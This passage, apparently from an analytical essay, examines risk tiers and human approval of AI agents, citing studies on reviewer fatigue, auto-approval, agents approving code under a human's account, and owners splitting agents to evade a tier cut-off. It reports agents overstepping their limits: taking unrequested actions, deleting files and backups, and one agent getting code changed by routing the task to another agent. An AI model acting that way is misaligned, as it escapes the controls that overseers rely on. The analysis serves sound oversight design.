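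Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. An automated check can cover every agent, so in the staffing model it would need to prevent only 58% of incidents to match the perfect tier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and a filter for dangerous commands will not catch an agent that gives bad legal advice. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also reports serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only a correlation, since users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

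People without a software background also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

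| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model, which passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The group with standing rules saw fewer approval requests than the first group but approved a larger share of the actions they hadn't asked for, so fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful. Most of their rules (114 of 140) told the assistant to ask. Some approvals were probably reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable.

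Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to say this than the rest (61% compared with 67%).

In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action. If these patterns hold more widely, agents in the high tier may get more approval requests but less attention to each. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey can't show what caused these differences.

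Reviewer fatigue can also hide a tiering mistake. A company might move an agent to a lower tier because reviewers approved its last 500 requests. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Before relaxing oversight, the company could check whether a sample of the 500 actions was harmless.

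Some users respond to constant approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Like other incident records, these reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

Sending fewer actions to a reviewer can, in theory, prevent more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer judged all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent only 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

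### Whether more approval means fewer failures

Companies often add another approval step after an incident. The best-known evidence on whether this helps comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people about how their organisations approve changes and how well their software releases go. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside board. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that damage a service and need repair. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the same finding from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used surveys from 2014 to 2017.

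The figure of 2.6 is weak evidence about safety because DORA grouped teams by four measures, including how often they release software and how long a finished change takes to go live. A board that meets every two weeks makes both worse even if it catches every bad change. The lack of a link with the failure rate is more relevant, but that finding is only correlational. Organisations with more failures may have set up boards because of them, which could hide a real benefit. DORA also surveyed everyone only once, and it recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their contacts, so the respondents may not be typical.

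Other research suggests that how organisations use approval matters more than whether they have it. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no correlation between sending all changes to a board and the failure rate, but a strong one between effective change management and keeping services available. The FCA found that firms with strong governance and risk management had more successful changes. However, Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) lists heavy reliance on manual review among factors from the same FCA research on failed changes.

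Boards in the FCA's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suggested that the boards worked more like "flight control", coordinating changes rather than checking them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because only 3.8% of major changes caused incidents. A board that rejected exactly those changes would still have approved about 96%.

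DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to have a colleague review each change, automate as many checks as possible, and flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It also warns that putting every change through the same process leaves people too little time for the ones that need real concentration. A small, accurate high tier fits this advice, but a high tier with 700 of 1,000 agents again leaves reviewers too little time for the ones that need close attention.

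### Approvals that no person gave

Oversight can also exist only in the records. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main code needed approval from an account other than its author's. All 263 changes in the next two weeks, excluding those made by automated bots, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead.

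Manji had decided some of these approvals and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. An auditor with only the GitHub records would have concluded that a second person approved every change. This is one small startup, but the same thing can happen anywhere that agents work through their users' accounts.

False assurance is most dangerous when it affects other decisions. For example, a manager who believes a person checks every change may let the agent work on more sensitive code. People's sense of control is also a poor warning sign. In Yan's experiment, all three groups felt about equally in control, although the group with standing rules had let through the most unrequested actions. Companies could keep logs to check what reviewers did, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

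### Staying under the cut-off

A cut-off gives an agent's owner a reason to aim for a score just below it. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) multiplies an access score (1 for reading, 2 for writing, 3 for both) by an independence score from 1 to 3. A fully independent agent that can read and write scores 9, which puts it in the top class. Its owner could split it into a reading agent that scores 3 and a writing agent that scores 6, and neither would be in the top class. If the two can exchange messages, they can still do everything the original agent could.

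To solve this, the assessor would have to score the pair's combined permissions. Using the higher of the pair's two scores wouldn't work, because the result would be 6. Huang gives no evidence that owners split agents to avoid oversight, and splitting can also be good practice. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* describes how software teams break large changes into small ones to contain risk. Splitting an agent reduces the risk if the writing agent accepts only a few fixed kinds of request, but achieves little if the writing agent does whatever the reading agent asks.

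Owners can also understate permissions, sometimes by mistake. Anthropic reports that 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code have rules that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic treats such a rule as practically the same as allowing any command. An assessor who reads "may run Python" on a form could easily mistake it for a narrow permission and give the agent too low a score.

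In the staffing model, every 13 risky agents wrongly left out of the high tier add about one incident a year. A low score gives each owner a faster launch and adds only a little to the company's risk, so owners have little reason to correct it. A company can reduce this problem by reading permissions from the access keys instead of asking the owner.

### Useful agents held back

Rating too many agents high also costs money. Suppose a high rating costs each agent's owner $1,000 a year in delays and paperwork. With a perfect tier of 200 agents, the company pays $200,000 to prevent 8.4 incidents, or about $24,000 each. With the crowded tier, it pays $700,000 to prevent three, or about $236,000 each. That may be acceptable for leaks of medical records, but it is far too much for $140 refunds.

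Owners may also respond by avoiding the process. Clinton (2026) argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents to company systems without telling the security team. These agents have no tier, and usually nobody can monitor them or switch them off. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, so his employer benefits when companies approve more agents, and he gives no figures for how often this happens. The concern is still plausible. If the owners of ten risky agents in a perfect high tier avoided the process, the company would expect about 0.8 more incidents a year because it would not be watching those agents.

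### When rough tiers are still worth having

A tier can be useful even if it doesn't predict incidents well. Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about a proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and under whose identity, how far the damage could spread, and whether staff can see its actions. The team can answer these without incident data, and a manager can understand why the answers led to a particular decision. A fitted model might rank agents better, but if nobody can tell why an agent scored high, its owner won't know what to change.

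Rough tiers can also reduce incidents by rewarding narrower permissions. Suppose the owners of 30% of the agents in the staffing model removed permissions the agents didn't need, and this halved those agents' risk. If risky agents were as likely to be included as the rest, the expected number of incidents would fall from 14.5 to 12.3. Close oversight of 200 randomly chosen agents would achieve about the same reduction, but it would require reviewers. Narrowing permissions would work even if the tiers had no predictive value, as long as owners actually removed the permissions and didn't just say so on the form.

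One of Clinton's examples shows how such limits can help when nobody foresees what an agent will do. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to technical failures. It could read logs, post messages and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later failure, the agent found the cause before any person arrived and asked a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, because the second agent's changes always needed review. The limit on the second agent worked, but the initial assessment had missed a way for the first agent to get code changed.

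Rough tiers are easiest to justify for rare, severe harm. Suppose a control costs $2,000 per agent each year and protects against a $100 million loss. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 1 in 50,000. No company could measure such a small difference from its own incidents, but an engineer can explain why a separate key for backups would have kept PocketOS's agent from deleting them.

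This reasoning can be abused, because almost any control seems worthwhile if someone imagines a large enough loss. A company can limit the abuse by asking exactly how the agent's permissions could lead to the loss and how the control would prevent it. Someone proposing a control would have to point to a problem such as a key that deletes both test data and backups, not just say that the agent is very capable.

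The precautionary case works best for controls that take little time once in place, such as spending limits, separate backup keys and blocked internet connections. Rating too many agents high does little harm then, because protecting one agent doesn't leave another less protected. The case is much weaker when the tier decides where scarce reviewers go, as the crowded tier showed. It fails when a company uses an untested low rating as a reason to stop basic checks. Precautionary ratings also give little protection against harm that needs few permissions, such as bad legal advice from an assistant that can only read.

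Companies should still test their tiers where incidents are common. A large company whose agents make hundreds of wrong refunds a year could find out within months whether its high-tier agents make more of them than its lower-tier agents, as long as it records exposure, such as how many refunds each agent handles, and accounts for differences in oversight and detection. If they don't, it should reassign its reviewers, even if it keeps using the same tiers to decide which agents need a spending limit.
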